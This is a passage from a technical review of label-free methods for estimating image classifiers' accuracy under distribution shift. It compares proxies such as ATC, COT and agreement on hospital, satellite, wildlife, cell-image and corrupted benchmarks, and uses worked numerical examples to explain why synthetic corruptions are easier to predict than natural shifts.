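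Some studies have fewer models than that in total. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranks six chest X-ray models under three shifts between hospitals, with two ways of using source labels, and reports rank correlations of up to 0.943. With six models, 0.943 means the order is right except for one swap between neighbours. A random order would do at least this well 0.8% of the time, so a single such result is fairly convincing. But at least one of six independent tests would reach it by chance about 5% of the time, so the highest of six values is weaker evidence than the same value from a single planned test.

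## New hospitals, places and time periods

Seven of ODP-Bench's datasets resemble the shifts that users face. Camelyon17 tests models on images from a new hospital, FMoW on satellite images from later years, iWildCam and TerraInc on photos from new wildlife cameras, RxRx1 on new laboratory batches, and ImageNet-Vid on video frames. CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, tests models on a subgroup of patients rather than on a new hospital. The table gives the rank correlations that Yu and colleagues found between each proxy and the models' true accuracies.

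| Proxy | Camelyon17 | CheXpert | FMoW | iWildCam | TerraInc | RxRx1 | ImageNet-Vid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.98 | −0.10 |
| COTT | 0.67 | −0.85 | 0.96 | 0.62 | −0.06 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| COT | 0.80 | −0.79 | 0.68 | 0.19 | −0.12 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Agreement between models | −0.64 | −0.53 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
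| Feature dispersion | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Neighbourhood invariance | −0.51 | −0.79 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.36 | −0.54 | 0.56 |
| DoC | −0.51 | −0.75 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.28 | −0.74 | −0.69 |
| MaNo | 0.06 | −0.47 | −0.31 | 0.02 | −0.07 | −0.36 | 0.61 |
| MDE | 0.32 | 0.54 | −0.67 | 0.01 | −0.48 | −0.89 | −0.60 |

No proxy has a correlation above 0.7 on more than three of the seven datasets. Results on ImageNet-C were a good guide to the natural datasets as a whole, but they are a worse guide to these seven. Agreement and ATC share the highest correlation on ImageNet-C, 0.93, while feature dispersion reaches only 0.58. But over the six datasets other than CheXpert, feature dispersion averages 0.61, ATC 0.53 and agreement 0.46. Feature dispersion and the nuclear norm are the only proxies with a positive correlation on all seven. With so few datasets, results from one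 more hospital could change the order of the proxies.

### A new hospital

On Camelyon17, a hospital would do worse choosing between models with several of the proxies than choosing at random. Suppose it compares two models drawn at random from the pool and picks the one with the higher score. If scores and accuracies are roughly normally distributed, it would pick the more accurate model about 80% of the time with COT, 60% with ATC, 32% with DoC and 27% with agreement, compared with 50% by chance. If it instead used agreement to pick the top scorer of all 90 models, that model's accuracy would on average be about 1.6 standard deviations below the pool's mean.

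Reversing the ranking does not help on every dataset. Agreement has a correlation of 0.86 on FMoW, so reversing the ranking there would turn a good ranking into a bad one.

Source accuracy does not reliably predict target accuracy on Camelyon17. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared the two for thousands of models and found a nearly linear relationship on many shifts, but not on this dataset. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance level) to 95% at the new one.

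They looked for the cause in several places:

- **Random variation in training.** Averaging each model over ten training runs left the scatter in place.
- **Pretraining.** Starting from networks trained on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation.
- **Variety in the training images.** Strong data augmentation, which alters the training images at random, reduced the scatter a lot but did not remove it. This would make sense if models differ in how much they rely on details such as stain colour.
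- **Similar patches.** All 85,054 test patches come from just ten slides. To imitate this, Miller and colleagues made many altered copies of a few CIFAR-10 images. Doing so with the test images increased the scatter much more than doing so with the training images.

The 85,054 Camelyon17 test patches come from only ten slides, which limits how precisely they can be used to judge a proxy. If 5% of the variation in whether a model is right about a patch lies between slides, the patches carry about as much information as 200 independent ones, and a measured accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points instead of 0.14. A ranking of models on Camelyon17 therefore depends partly on how they handle those ten slides.

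Baek and colleagues confirmed that source and target accuracy had only a weak linear relationship, with an R² of 0.26. They also measured the error of several proxies' accuracy estimates. The table gives the mean absolute error (MAE) in percentage points for four of the shifts. ALine-D is their agreement-based method, and GDE uses the unadjusted disagreement rate between models as its estimate of the error rate.

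| Proxy | Camelyon17 | iWildCam | FMoW | RxRx1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALine-D | 5.5 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| GDE | 6.8 | 7.4 | 9.0 | 8.7 |
| ATC | 11.9 | 12.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Average confidence | 13.3 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| DoC | 13.6 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 0.8 |

On Camelyon17, agreement gives the best accuracy estimates in Baek and colleagues' study but the worst model ranking in ODP-Bench. The model pools differ, since Baek and colleagues took theirs from Miller and colleagues' collection, while Yu and colleagues started every network from ImageNet weights. With an average error of 5.5 points, the estimates can also put models of similar accuracy in the wrong order.

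Shared mistakes could produce the negative correlation. If an unfamiliar stain causes two models to each label 95% of the patches as tumour, they agree on at least 90% of patches. But if half of the patches are normal tissue, neither model can be more than 55% accurate. Two models that are each 85% accurate, with independent errors, agree on only 74.5% of patches, so agreement would rank the less accurate pair higher.

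The method's label-free check, which tests whether the agreement rates lie on a line, would at least have shown a user where the method was less reliable. The rates lie on a line on FMoW and RxRx1, where agreement ranks the models well, but not on Camelyon17 and iWildCam, where it ranks them badly or only moderately well.

COT relies on class frequencies staying the same. They do in Camelyon17, which has equal shares of tumour and normal tissue, but they might not in a real move between hospitals. When a model is nearly certain about every patch, COT's estimated error is the difference between the share of patches the model labels as tumour and one half. A model that labels 90% of patches as tumour therefore gets an estimated error of 40%, and its true error is at least 40%.

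If only 10% of the new hospital's patches contained tumour, the same calculation would reverse the ranking. A perfect model would label 10% as tumour and get an estimated error of 40%. A model that labelled half the patches as tumour would get an estimated error of zero, although at least 40% of its answers would be wrong. The correlation of 0.80 is therefore weak evidence that COT would work after a real move between hospitals.

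### Ill women in a chest X-ray collection

The CheXpert experiment shows how COT performs when class frequencies change. Yu and colleagues trained models to detect illness from chest X-rays, then tested them on women who are ill, a group on which such models tend to do badly. All 661 target images are correctly labelled "ill", so accuracy is the share of ill women whom the model detects, and a model that called everybody ill would score 100%.

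Suppose that half of the source patients are ill, but all of the target images come from ill women. One model detects 95% of these women and another detects 60%, and both are nearly certain about each image. COT has to assign "healthy" to half of the images, so it estimates 55% accuracy for the better model and 90% for the worse one. This reversal would be expected to produce negative correlations like the −0.79 for COT and −0.85 for COTT, and Yu and colleagues also suggest that the assumption about class frequencies is the likely cause.

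The other negative values need a different explanation, because proxies do not always fail on a target with a single class. When Yu and colleagues ranked models on each of the seven PACS classes separately, five proxies, including DoC, agreement and neighbourhood invariance, had average correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. They conclude that proxies fail on the subgroup datasets because of misleading associations in the training data, such as one between a patient's sex and the diagnosis. The PACS classes have no strong association of this kind.

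MDE's correlation is positive on both Camelyon17 and CheXpert, so a hospital that reversed MDE's sign based on CIFAR-10-C results would be wrong on both datasets.

### Skin photographs and MRI scans from other clinics

Li and colleagues tested the accuracy estimates of MOVAL, the 2026 method that corrects a model's confidence separately for each class. They used 95 corrupted versions each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and seven collections of skin-lesion images. For the skin task, they trained a network on 70% of HAM10000, which contains seven types of lesion, and took the test collections from other institutions. The table gives the MAE in points.

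| Method | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 | Skin images from other institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.6 | 46.7 | 20.8 |
| DoC | 11.7 | 9.0 | 15.3 |
| ATC | 4.1 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| MOVAL, combining several scores | 2.8 | 2.5 | 3.9 |

ATC's error is twice as large on the skin images as on the corrupted ones, and MOVAL's is about 40% to 55% larger. The tasks and networks also differ, so the table does not isolate the effect of natural images. Li and colleagues trained the CIFAR networks on deliberately unbalanced data, which may help explain why average confidence has very large errors there.

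Class frequencies vary widely across the skin collections. Harmless moles make up 67% of HAM10000, 34% of BCN and 99% of VIE. VIE has 4,331 moles and 34 melanomas, so a network's accuracy on it depends almost entirely on how well it recognises moles. An average error of 3.9 points under such changes is a good result, though it covers just seven collections, with a standard deviation of 3.8.

Accuracy may be the wrong measure for a clinic. Li and colleagues also estimated sensitivity, the share of each type of lesion that the network recognises. MOVAL's sensitivity estimates were off by an average of 23 points on the skin images, compared with 9.5 on corrupted CIFAR-10 and 15.1 on corrupted CIFAR-100. A clinic could therefore have a close estimate of overall accuracy but little idea how many melanomas the network misses.

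MRI scans allow a fairer comparison, because Li and colleagues applied the same networks and the same method to synthetic and natural shifts. The networks perform segmentation, which means that they mark the part of a scan that belongs to an organ or a lesion. The usual measure of success is the Dice score,

Dice = 2 · (correctly marked volume) / (marked volume + true volume),

which is 100% for a perfect match. The synthetic shifts are 65 or 83 programmed changes to the scans' geometry, appearance and noise. The natural shifts are scans from other scanners or sites. The table gives MOVAL's average error in estimating the Dice score, in points.

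| Task | Synthetic changes | Other scanners or sites |
|---|---|---|
| Heart | 4.3 (65 changes) | 2.6 (4 sites) |
| Prostate | 1.7 (83 changes) | 1.6 (5 datasets) |
| Brain lesions after a stroke | 2.1 (83 changes) | 25.5 (12 scanners) |

For the heart and the prostate, MOVAL's error is no larger on natural shifts than on synthetic ones, but for brain lesions it is twelve times as large. Synthetic tests alone would not have revealed this failure, because their errors were about two points for both the prostate and the brain lesions. On the brain scans from other scanners, every variant that Li and colleagues tried had an error of at least 16.8 points.

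The paper's headline figure hides this failure. Li and colleagues report an average error of 7.7 points for three-dimensional segmentation, about half that of the best earlier method. That average covers four results for prostate and brain lesions, three with errors of around two points and one with an error of 25.5.

The formula for the estimate suggests how it could go wrong. MOVAL has no true outline, so it replaces the true volume with the sum of the network's calibrated probabilities p over all points of the scan:

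estimated Dice = 2 · (sum of p over the marked points) / (number of marked points + sum of p over all points).

Suppose a lesion covers 1,000 points. The network marks 300 with a probability of 0.9 and gives the other 700 a probability near zero. The true Dice score is 600/1,300, or 46%, but the estimate is 540/570, or 95%, because the missed part of the lesion adds almost nothing to the sum. Calibration on the source scans can lower all such estimates, but it cannot show which scanner makes the network miss more.

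The synthetic test was also easier because Li and colleagues applied the programmed changes to the validation scans on which they had calibrated MOVAL, while the natural test had new patients as well as new scanners. Li and colleagues advise users to apply MOVAL only where the patients and the labelling rules stay the same, and to label a small sample when MOVAL's component scores disagree strongly.

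### Satellite images and wildlife cameras

Under geographical shift, ATC and COTT both reach 0.96 on FMoW's satellite images and agreement reaches 0.86. But no proxy exceeds 0.7 on the wildlife camera images of iWildCam and TerraInc.

FMoW's target data come from later years and the same five world regions, so the dataset does not isolate a change of place. Baek and colleagues found an R² of 0.998 between source and target accuracy on FMoW, so ranking the models by source accuracy would probably have worked about as well as using a proxy. ATC and COTT use labelled source data, which may account for much of their success. MaNo and neighbourhood invariance, which do not use it, have correlations of −0.31 and 0.30.

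On iWildCam, the R² between source and target accuracy was 0.74. Miller and colleagues found that the relation depends on how a model was trained. They scored models by averaging over species, so rare species counted as much as common ones. Networks pretrained on ImageNet lay fairly close to one line (R² of 0.88), while those trained only on wildlife photographs scattered more widely around another (R² of 0.54). For the pretrained networks, the position of the line also seemed to depend on weight decay, a training setting that keeps a network's weights small. A park comparing models from several suppliers would probably find that they fall on a mixture of such lines.

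Some labels are wrong because annotators labelled short bursts of photographs as a whole, so an empty frame can be tagged with an animal that appeared a moment earlier. A model that correctly answers "empty" is then counted as wrong. When Miller and colleagues left out the doubtful frames, R² rose by only 0.01 or 0.02, so these mistakes explain little of the scatter.

The best proxy on iWildCam depends on whether the goal is to rank models or to estimate their accuracy. ATC has the highest rank correlation, 0.67, but Baek and colleagues found that its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 12.1 points. Average confidence had an error of 4.5 points, slightly lower than that of their own agreement method.

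TerraInc is smaller, with ten classes and four camera locations. Yu and colleagues held out each location in turn and averaged the results, and no proxy did better than 0.44. They built the pool of models in the same way for NICO++'s new backgrounds, where ATC reached 0.97, so the pool's construction does not explain the low scores on TerraInc. Moving a wildlife camera changes the animals, the light and the viewing angle as well as the background. COT and COTT have small negative correlations on TerraInc, which could happen if the mix of animals differs between locations.

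### Laboratory batches

RxRx1, a dataset of cell images with 1,139 classes, is a natural shift on which many proxies work well. Six score above 0.7, and ATC, COTT and agreement all reach 0.98.

As with FMoW, some of this success may come from labelled source data, because Baek and colleagues also found a strong linear relation between source and target accuracy on RxRx1. But the nuclear norm and feature dispersion use no source labels and still reach 0.88 and 0.86, so the predictions on the new batches must themselves contain useful information.

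Agreement does well here even though GDE assumes well-calibrated models and these are badly calibrated. Yu and colleagues found much higher calibration error on RxRx1 than on ImageNet's artistic renditions, but agreement ranked the models better on RxRx1 (0.98 against 0.93).

DoC's correlation of −0.74 looks like a complete failure, yet Baek and colleagues measured an average error of only 0.8 points for DoC's accuracy estimates on the same dataset. The two papers probably score different quantities. Yu and colleagues describe their DoC score as the difference between a model's average confidence on the target and on the source. Baek and colleagues also use the source accuracy, from which they subtract the drop in confidence. An invented example, in per cent, shows how much this step can matter:

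| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy | 40 | 20 |
| Drop in confidence on the target | 15 | 8 |
| DoC's accuracy estimate | 25 | 12 |
| True target accuracy | 25 | 12 |

Both estimates are exact, but ranking by the drop alone puts model B first because a better model has more accuracy to lose. DoC's negative correlations on RxRx1, Camelyon17 and ImageNet-Vid may therefore be partly due to how the benchmark scores it. On Camelyon17, the full estimates were also poor, with an average error of 13.6 points.

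### From video frames to later years

ImageNet-Vid, which Yu and colleagues list as a shift in time, contains 22,179 video frames from 30 classes. Across the same 109 networks, ATC has a correlation of 0.99 on ImageNet-V2 but −0.10 on these frames. The nuclear norm, COT and COTT all have correlations above 0.7 on the frames.

These results are weak evidence about a classifier that has been in use for several years. Frames from one video may be a fraction of a second apart, and they differ from ImageNet's photographs mainly because video has motion blur and awkward views, not because the world has changed. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the dataset has far fewer independent images than its size suggests. The small error of average confidence in Guillory and colleagues' test suggests that estimating accuracy on such frames can be easy even where ranking the networks is hard.

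FMoW is better evidence about shifts over time, since its training images end in 2013 and its test images start in 2016. The high correlations for ATC, COTT and agreement are encouraging, but they cover only one task and one interval, and the ranking of the models hardly changed over that interval.

Conditions can also change within hours. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested proxies on radar recordings of the sea off Yantai, China. The radar recorded for about a minute every hour over three days in November 2022, which gave 71 recordings in calm to rough conditions. The team trained eight detectors, each on a different recording, and estimated each detector's error rate on the other 70 recordings, for 560 estimates in all.

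They grouped the estimates by the detector's true error rate and weighted every group equally, so that the many hours with low error did not outweigh the few with high error. In the simplest task, telling targets from waves, the estimates were off by an average of 32.2 points for average confidence, 31.5 for DoC and 27.1 for ATC. All three did worst in the hours when the detector failed most often, because its confidence stayed high when it was wrong. Two new methods, which work much like COT and COTT by comparing the detector's outputs with the class frequencies in the training data, were off by only 3.8 and 2.2 points.

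Those frequencies probably changed little over the three days, because two of the targets were steel buoys fixed in the radar's view and the team added another by simulation. The new methods' main assumption would be much less likely to hold in a harbour where traffic varies through the day.

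## Why accuracy is easier to predict under corruptions

Many proxies predict accuracy better on corrupted images than on images from a new hospital or of a new group of people. Labelled source data and unlabelled target images do not determine a model's accuracy on the target, so any proxy can work only if something restricts how the target differs from the source. Corruptions restrict this difference more tightly than most natural shifts do.

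### What unlabelled data leave open

Garg and colleagues state a limit on predicting accuracy that holds even for someone who knows the whole source distribution, including its labels, and exactly how often each input occurs in the target. According to their Proposition 1, this information determines every classifier's accuracy on the target if and only if it determines the target's P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the input.

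Anyone who knows P(Y|X) and the frequency of each input can calculate a classifier's accuracy, which proves one direction. For the other direction, suppose two versions of P(Y|X), A and B, both fit the available information but give different probabilities of illness for some scans. A classifier could answer "healthy" for the scans where illness is more likely under A than under B, and "ill" for those where it is less likely. Its expected error on all of these scans is higher under A, so its accuracy depends on which version is true, and that can't be determined from the available information.

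Garg and colleagues therefore conclude (Corollary 1) that no method can estimate the accuracy of arbitrary classifiers under every kind of shift. They illustrate this with two normal distributions, and the numbers below are a concrete case of their example.

A blood test gives each patient a value x. The mean of x is −1 among healthy patients and 1 among ill patients, and the standard deviation is 1 in both groups. Half of the source patients are ill. A classifier labels a patient ill when x is above 1, so it misses half of the ill patients and wrongly flags 2.3% of the healthy ones. Its source accuracy is 73.9%.

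In the target, 90% of the values follow the curve around −1 and 10% follow the curve around 1. Nobody has labels for these patients, and two accounts fit the data equally well:

- **Label shift.** Illness has become rarer, and only 10% of patients now have it. Healthy and ill patients each have the same range of values as before.
- **Covariate shift.** Low values have become more common, but each value carries the same risk as before, which is P(ill|x) = 1/(1 + e^(−2x)). Averaged over the new values, 28% of patients are ill.

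| | Source | Target under label shift | Target under covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who are ill | 50% | 10% | 28% |
| Chance of illness at x = 0 | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Accuracy of the classifier | 73.9% | 93.0% | 78.4% |

A proxy receives the same classifier, source data and target values in both cases, so it gives the same estimate. That estimate must be at least 7.3 points off in one of them. More unlabelled patients would not help, since the example already assumes the distribution of x is known exactly.

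Garg and colleagues conclude that the two accuracies differ for every classifier, but their derivation contains a sign error. With the cut-off at 0 instead of 1, for example, accuracy is 84.1% under both kinds of shift. The error does not affect the corollary, which requires only one classifier with two possible accuracies.

A user who knows which kind of shift has occurred can try to correct for it by weighting the labelled source examples. Under covariate shift, the user weights each example by how much more common its input is in the target. Under label shift, the weight is how much more common its class is, which the user can usually estimate from the unlabelled data. But weighting by inputs works only if every target input could also occur in the source, and few ordinary photographs look like heavily corrupted ones. Garg and colleagues extend the method to cases where only some summary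 of the image, such as the object's shape, keeps its relation to the label. The user would then have to know the right summary and be able to compute it from a blurred image.

Theory therefore does not guarantee that proxies work on corruptions. Their success depends on what the corruptions leave unchanged and on how neural networks happen to respond to the changes.

### Fixed labels and class frequencies

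Corrupted copies keep their original labels, which rules out the label-shift explanation in the example. It also favors COT, COTT and the nuclear norm, which all rely on assumptions about class frequencies. Deng and colleagues report that scores of this type, which combine confidence with the spread of predictions over classes, remain reliable under moderate class imbalance but may fail when it is severe.

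Corruptions keep class frequencies fixed by construction, but this advantage cannot fully explain why accuracy is easier to predict under them. Camelyon17 also has fixed class frequencies, but only two of ten proxies ranked models well at its new hospital. Fixed frequencies also do not explain why DoC, which does not use them directly, often does well on corruptions.

### Lost information and falling confidence

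Noise, blur and fog all make an object harder to recognise. If a network's confidence falls along with its accuracy as images lose information, a confidence-based proxy can track the drop in accuracy.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that networks' predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. This constant is close to the best prediction a network could make without using the input. For a classifier, that prediction is the class frequencies in the training data, so a CIFAR-10 network would drift towards a probability of 10% for each class.

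A small model trained to distinguish the test set from the training data measured how unfamiliar the test set was. Its score is 0.5 if the two are indistinguishable and 1 if it can separate them perfectly. Across eight datasets, the main network's predictions generally moved closer to the constant as unfamiliarity grew.

Kang and colleagues also looked for the mechanism. A layer of a network computes σ(Wφ + b), where φ is the features from the previous layer, W the learned weights, b learned constants and σ a simple non-linear function. On training images, φ lies mostly in directions to which W responds strongly. When they rotated handwritten digits or added noise to CIFAR-10 images, φ moved away from those directions and Wφ shrank, especially in the later layers. The output then depended mainly on the constants, which by themselves produced predictions close to the class frequencies in the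 training data. They also proved results that support this mechanism for a simplified type of network.

Such a drift would help average confidence predict accuracy at both ends of the severity scale. If a ten-class network is calibrated on clean images, its average confidence there matches its accuracy. When a corruption destroys all information, the network's confidence drops to about 10%. Its accuracy on balanced classes is also 10%, whichever class it picks, so the two match again. This depends on class frequencies staying fixed. If nearly all patients belong to one class, a two-class network that is 50% confident about every uninformative scan could be right on 99% of them, or on 1%.

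Between the two ends, confidence can fall more slowly than accuracy. In Garg and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, average confidence differed from accuracy by 11.9 points on corrupted images even after temperature scaling, compared with 6.9 on the re-collected test set. A consistent lag like this makes confidence a poor estimate of accuracy, but the two can still be highly correlated.

Kang and colleagues showed experimentally that the drift occurs, but the idea that it causes proxies to succeed on corruptions remains a conjecture. They observed the same drift on several natural shifts, including artistic renditions, sketches and the new subpopulations in BREEDS, so it does not separate synthetic from natural data. Whether the new images look unfamiliar to the network may matter more. There were exceptions, such as adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network.

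### Shortcuts that stop working

CelebA contains many men and many blond people, so a photograph of a blond man can resemble the training images. But because most of the blond people are women, a network trained on CelebA can learn to use signs of a person's sex as a shortcut for predicting hair color. Yu and colleagues note that such networks tend to classify blond men as "not blond" with high confidence.

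Suppose a network adds up its evidence for "blond" into a total z and converts it into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For a blond woman, hair colour contributes 1 and the shortcut contributes 3, so z is 4 and the network is 98% confident in the right answer. For a blond man, hair colour still contributes 1 but the shortcut contributes −3, so z is −2 and the network is 88% confident in the wrong answer. If blur instead shrinks both contributions for the woman to a quarter, z is 1 and confidence falls to 73%. Confidence is therefore 25 points lower under blur but only 10 points lower when the shortcut fails.

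In *active learning*, a model selects the examples that people should label next, usually those it is least certain about. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) shows how a shortcut can make this fail, using a simple classifier with one stable feature and one shortcut feature. The classifier is wrong but highly confident throughout a large region, so it never selects examples from that region and instead selects uncertain ones that it already classifies correctly. A confidence-based proxy misses the same errors for the same reason.

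Yu and colleagues tested the role of shortcuts by ranking models on one PACS class at a time. Each target contains a single class, like the blond men in CelebA or the ill women in CheXpert, but has no strong shortcut. The table compares average rank correlations for the five proxies they used.

| Proxy | PACS, all classes together | PACS, one class at a time | CelebA, Waterbirds and CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
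| Agreement between models | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| Neighbourhood invariance | 0.83 | 0.81 | −0.32 |
| ATC | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| DoC | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| MaNo | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.05 |

Splitting PACS by class did not make the proxies collapse, and two of them improved. A single-class target is therefore not enough to make these proxies fail, which supports the view that shortcuts play a key role. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of shortcuts, because the three subgroup datasets each have two classes while PACS has seven, and the images and models also differ.

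Waterbirds and NICO++ both test models on new backgrounds. In Waterbirds, the background is a shortcut because water birds usually appear over water in the training data. In the target, they appear over land. The settings in NICO++, such as grass or dim light, are less closely tied to particular classes. The average rank correlation is 0.86 on NICO++ and 0.34 on Waterbirds, excluding MDE and the two optimal-transport methods, which are at a disadvantage when the target has a single class.

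Yu and colleagues suggest that proxies do well on NICO++ because its shifts are mostly covariate shift. They cite earlier measurements showing more covariate shift and less concept shift in NICO++ than in similar datasets. They proposed this explanation after seeing one result, and did not test it by varying the amount of concept shift.

### A changing shortcut that ATC can handle

A confidence-based proxy can still predict accuracy when a shortcut stops working. For example, Garg and colleagues prove that ATC gives the right accuracy on the simple task mentioned earlier. Here is a version of that task with numbers.

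Each example has a stable feature u, which is positive for one class and negative for the other. Its absolute value is uniformly distributed between 1 and 5. Each example also has a shortcut feature v, which is either 1 or −1 and has the same sign as u in 90% of source examples. The classifier predicts the class from the sign of u + 2v, and its confidence grows with the absolute value of that sum.

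When the shortcut agrees with u, the classifier is always right and the sum has a size of at least 3. When the shortcut is misleading, the classifier is wrong if the size of u is below 2, as it is in a quarter of these examples. The source error is therefore 2.5%.

ATC sets its threshold at 0.5 because 2.5% of source examples fall below that value. These are the misleading examples in which u has a size between 1.5 and 2.5, and half of them are mistakes and half are correct. The number of mistakes above the threshold, where u is between 1 and 1.5, equals the number of correct answers below it, so ATC's two kinds of misclassification cancel out.

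| Data | Misleading examples | Size of u | True accuracy | ATC's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 10% | 1 to 5 | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| The shortcut fails more often | 60% | 1 to 5 | 85% | 85% |
| The stable feature is weaker | 10% | 1 to 2 | 90% | 95% |
| Both changes | 60% | 1 to 2 | 40% | 70% |

The estimate stays exact when the share of misleading examples changes, because those examples are otherwise unchanged. When the stable feature shrinks to between 1 and 2, all misleading examples become mistakes but only half of them fall below the threshold, so ATC overestimates accuracy. With these numbers, the bias begins once the upper limit of u drops below 2.5.

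With finite data, the guarantee depends on the number of misleading examples in the source, because only they determine the threshold. With 10,000 source examples, 10% of them misleading, the theorem guarantees an estimate within 7.1 points of the true accuracy with 95% probability. In a simulation of the same model, average confidence, DoC and GDE all misestimated accuracy as the shortcut changed. Garg and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's poor calibration.

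Blur plausibly acts like a weakening of the stable feature. Taken literally, the model then predicts that ATC does worse on blur than on failed shortcuts, but the ODP-Bench results suggest the opposite. ATC's rank correlation is 0.95 on CIFAR-10-C and between 0.05 and 0.39 on the three subgroup datasets, where exact accuracy estimates would have ranked the classifiers perfectly. Part of the shortfall may be noise, as the CelebA target has only 180 images, but the model's assumptions probably fail too. The model assumes that every mistake and every low-confidence answer occurs on a misleading example, whereas many source mistakes on real photographs have other causes, such as poor lighting, and also help set the threshold.

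### Several causes at once

A new hospital can have different patients and a different scanner, whereas a corruption benchmark changes only how the image is recorded. For tabular data, *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* similarly distinguishes changes in the population from changes in how the data pipeline produces the recorded values.

One of its examples is a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. People who listen less are more likely to leave. A fall in recorded listening can mean that subscribers really listen less, or that a failed database join has replaced their activity with zeros. The experiment simulated each of these changes and then both together, and compared two ways of estimating the model's F1-score, a measure that combines how many leavers the model finds with how many of its alarms are correct:

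- Importance weighting assumes that the population has changed. It gives more weight to earlier subscribers who resemble the current ones.
- Optimal transport assumes that only the records have changed. It pairs current subscribers with earlier ones and carries over their known outcomes. (This differs from COT, which works with a model's predictions.)

The table gives the average error in points, next to the error from assuming that performance has not changed.

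| What changed | No change assumed | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers listen less | 12 | 1 | 41 |
| The join fails for half of the records | 9 | 16 | 5 |
| Both | 6 | 11 | 36 |

Each method works only for the cause it assumes. Importance weighting fails on the broken join because it treats active subscribers with zeros in their records as people who have stopped listening. When both changes occur, either method is worse than assuming nothing has changed.

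A corrupted photograph is like the failed join because the subject is the same and only the record of it is worse. Someone who tested the methods only on failed joins would choose optimal transport, which is off by 41 points when subscribers' behaviour changes. Testing only on corrupted images could likewise lead to choosing a method that is inaccurate under natural shifts.

The proposed remedy takes older, labelled data, damages it in the same way as the current data, reweights it to match the current population, and measures the model's performance on the result. With simulated missing values in the subscriber data, the average error in estimated accuracy was 3.0 points, compared with 4.5 when the method reproduced only the population change, 12.3 when it reproduced only the faults, and 13.5 when it assumed unchanged performance.

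The remedy requires a record of pipeline faults, and its errors grew when some faults remained unidentified. In a twelve-week illustration, it also missed a sharp decline in week 8, when the share of people leaving nearly doubled for unknown reasons. All the faults were simulated, and none of the data were images. The experiments show that estimators that assume a single cause can fail when causes are mixed. This may be why image proxies perform poorly at new hospitals, but that is conjecture.

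The number of sources of variation does not explain the results on images. Yu and colleagues point out that five proxies are effective on PACS and OfficeHome, which have four styles each, but only two are effective on DomainNet, which has six. NICO++ also has six settings, and nine proxies are effective there. The size of the shift does not explain the results either, because Yu and colleagues regard NICO++ and ObjectNet as strong shifts, and many proxies still work on both.

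### Corruptions that are hard to predict

Accuracy is harder to predict under some corruptions than under many natural shifts. Miller and colleagues trained many models on CIFAR-10, plotted their accuracy on new data against their source accuracy with the usual Φ⁻¹ rescaling of both axes, and measured how closely the points followed a straight line. If the fit is close, source accuracy alone is enough to rank the models on the new data.

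| New data | R² of the line |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.2, re-collected images | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10.1, re-collected images | 0.995 |
| STL-10, another photograph collection | 0.995 |
| CINIC-10, shrunken ImageNet photographs | 0.991 |
| Fog | 0.990 |
| Brightness | 0.940 |
| Gaussian noise matched to the variation in CIFAR-10 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

All four natural datasets have a closer fit than any corruption in the table. Ordinary Gaussian noise, which is equally strong in every direction and independent for each pixel, has by far the worst fit.

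Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of when a line should appear. The two classes are clouds of points with a normal distribution, equally wide in every direction, and the classifiers are linear. The shift moves the centres of the clouds partly in a random direction, multiplies the original distance between them by a factor a, and multiplies the width by a factor g. For data with many dimensions, nearly every classifier then satisfies

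Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) ≈ (a/g) · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy).

With a = 0.7 and g = 1, a source accuracy of 95% becomes 87.5%, and 80% becomes 72.2%. All classifiers fall on the same line, so their order does not change.

The line can break if the data vary more in some directions than in others. Consider two classifiers that each use a single feature. For the coarse feature, the class centres are 2 units from the boundary and the standard deviation is 1. For the fine feature, both numbers are ten times smaller. Each classifier has a source accuracy of 97.7%, because the ratio is 2 in both cases. Now add noise:

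| | Coarse feature | Fine feature |
|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| After noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 on both features | 96.3% | 65.3% |
| After noise with half of each feature's own standard deviation | 96.3% | 96.3% |

The two classifiers have identical source accuracies, but noise of equal strength barely affects the one that uses the coarse feature and ruins the other. Noise scaled to each feature's variation affects both classifiers equally. This agrees with the CIFAR-10 experiment, where matching the noise to the variation in the images raised R² from 0.44 to 0.93.

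If noise changes the order of the models, ALine-S cannot rank them correctly, because it keeps the order of their source accuracies.

The mathematical model assumes that the random part of the shift is independent of the classifiers. If someone chooses its direction to lower the accuracy of particular classifiers, the line can disappear. ImageNet-A comes close to this among natural datasets, since its photographs were selected because one network misclassified them. Training on additional data from a related source can also move classifiers off the line.

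Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not fully explain why accuracy under fog follows a line while accuracy under ordinary noise does not. They also found that accuracy under many corruptions follows a line more closely on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, but did not establish why.

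## Whether better-chosen synthetic shifts can stand in for natural ones

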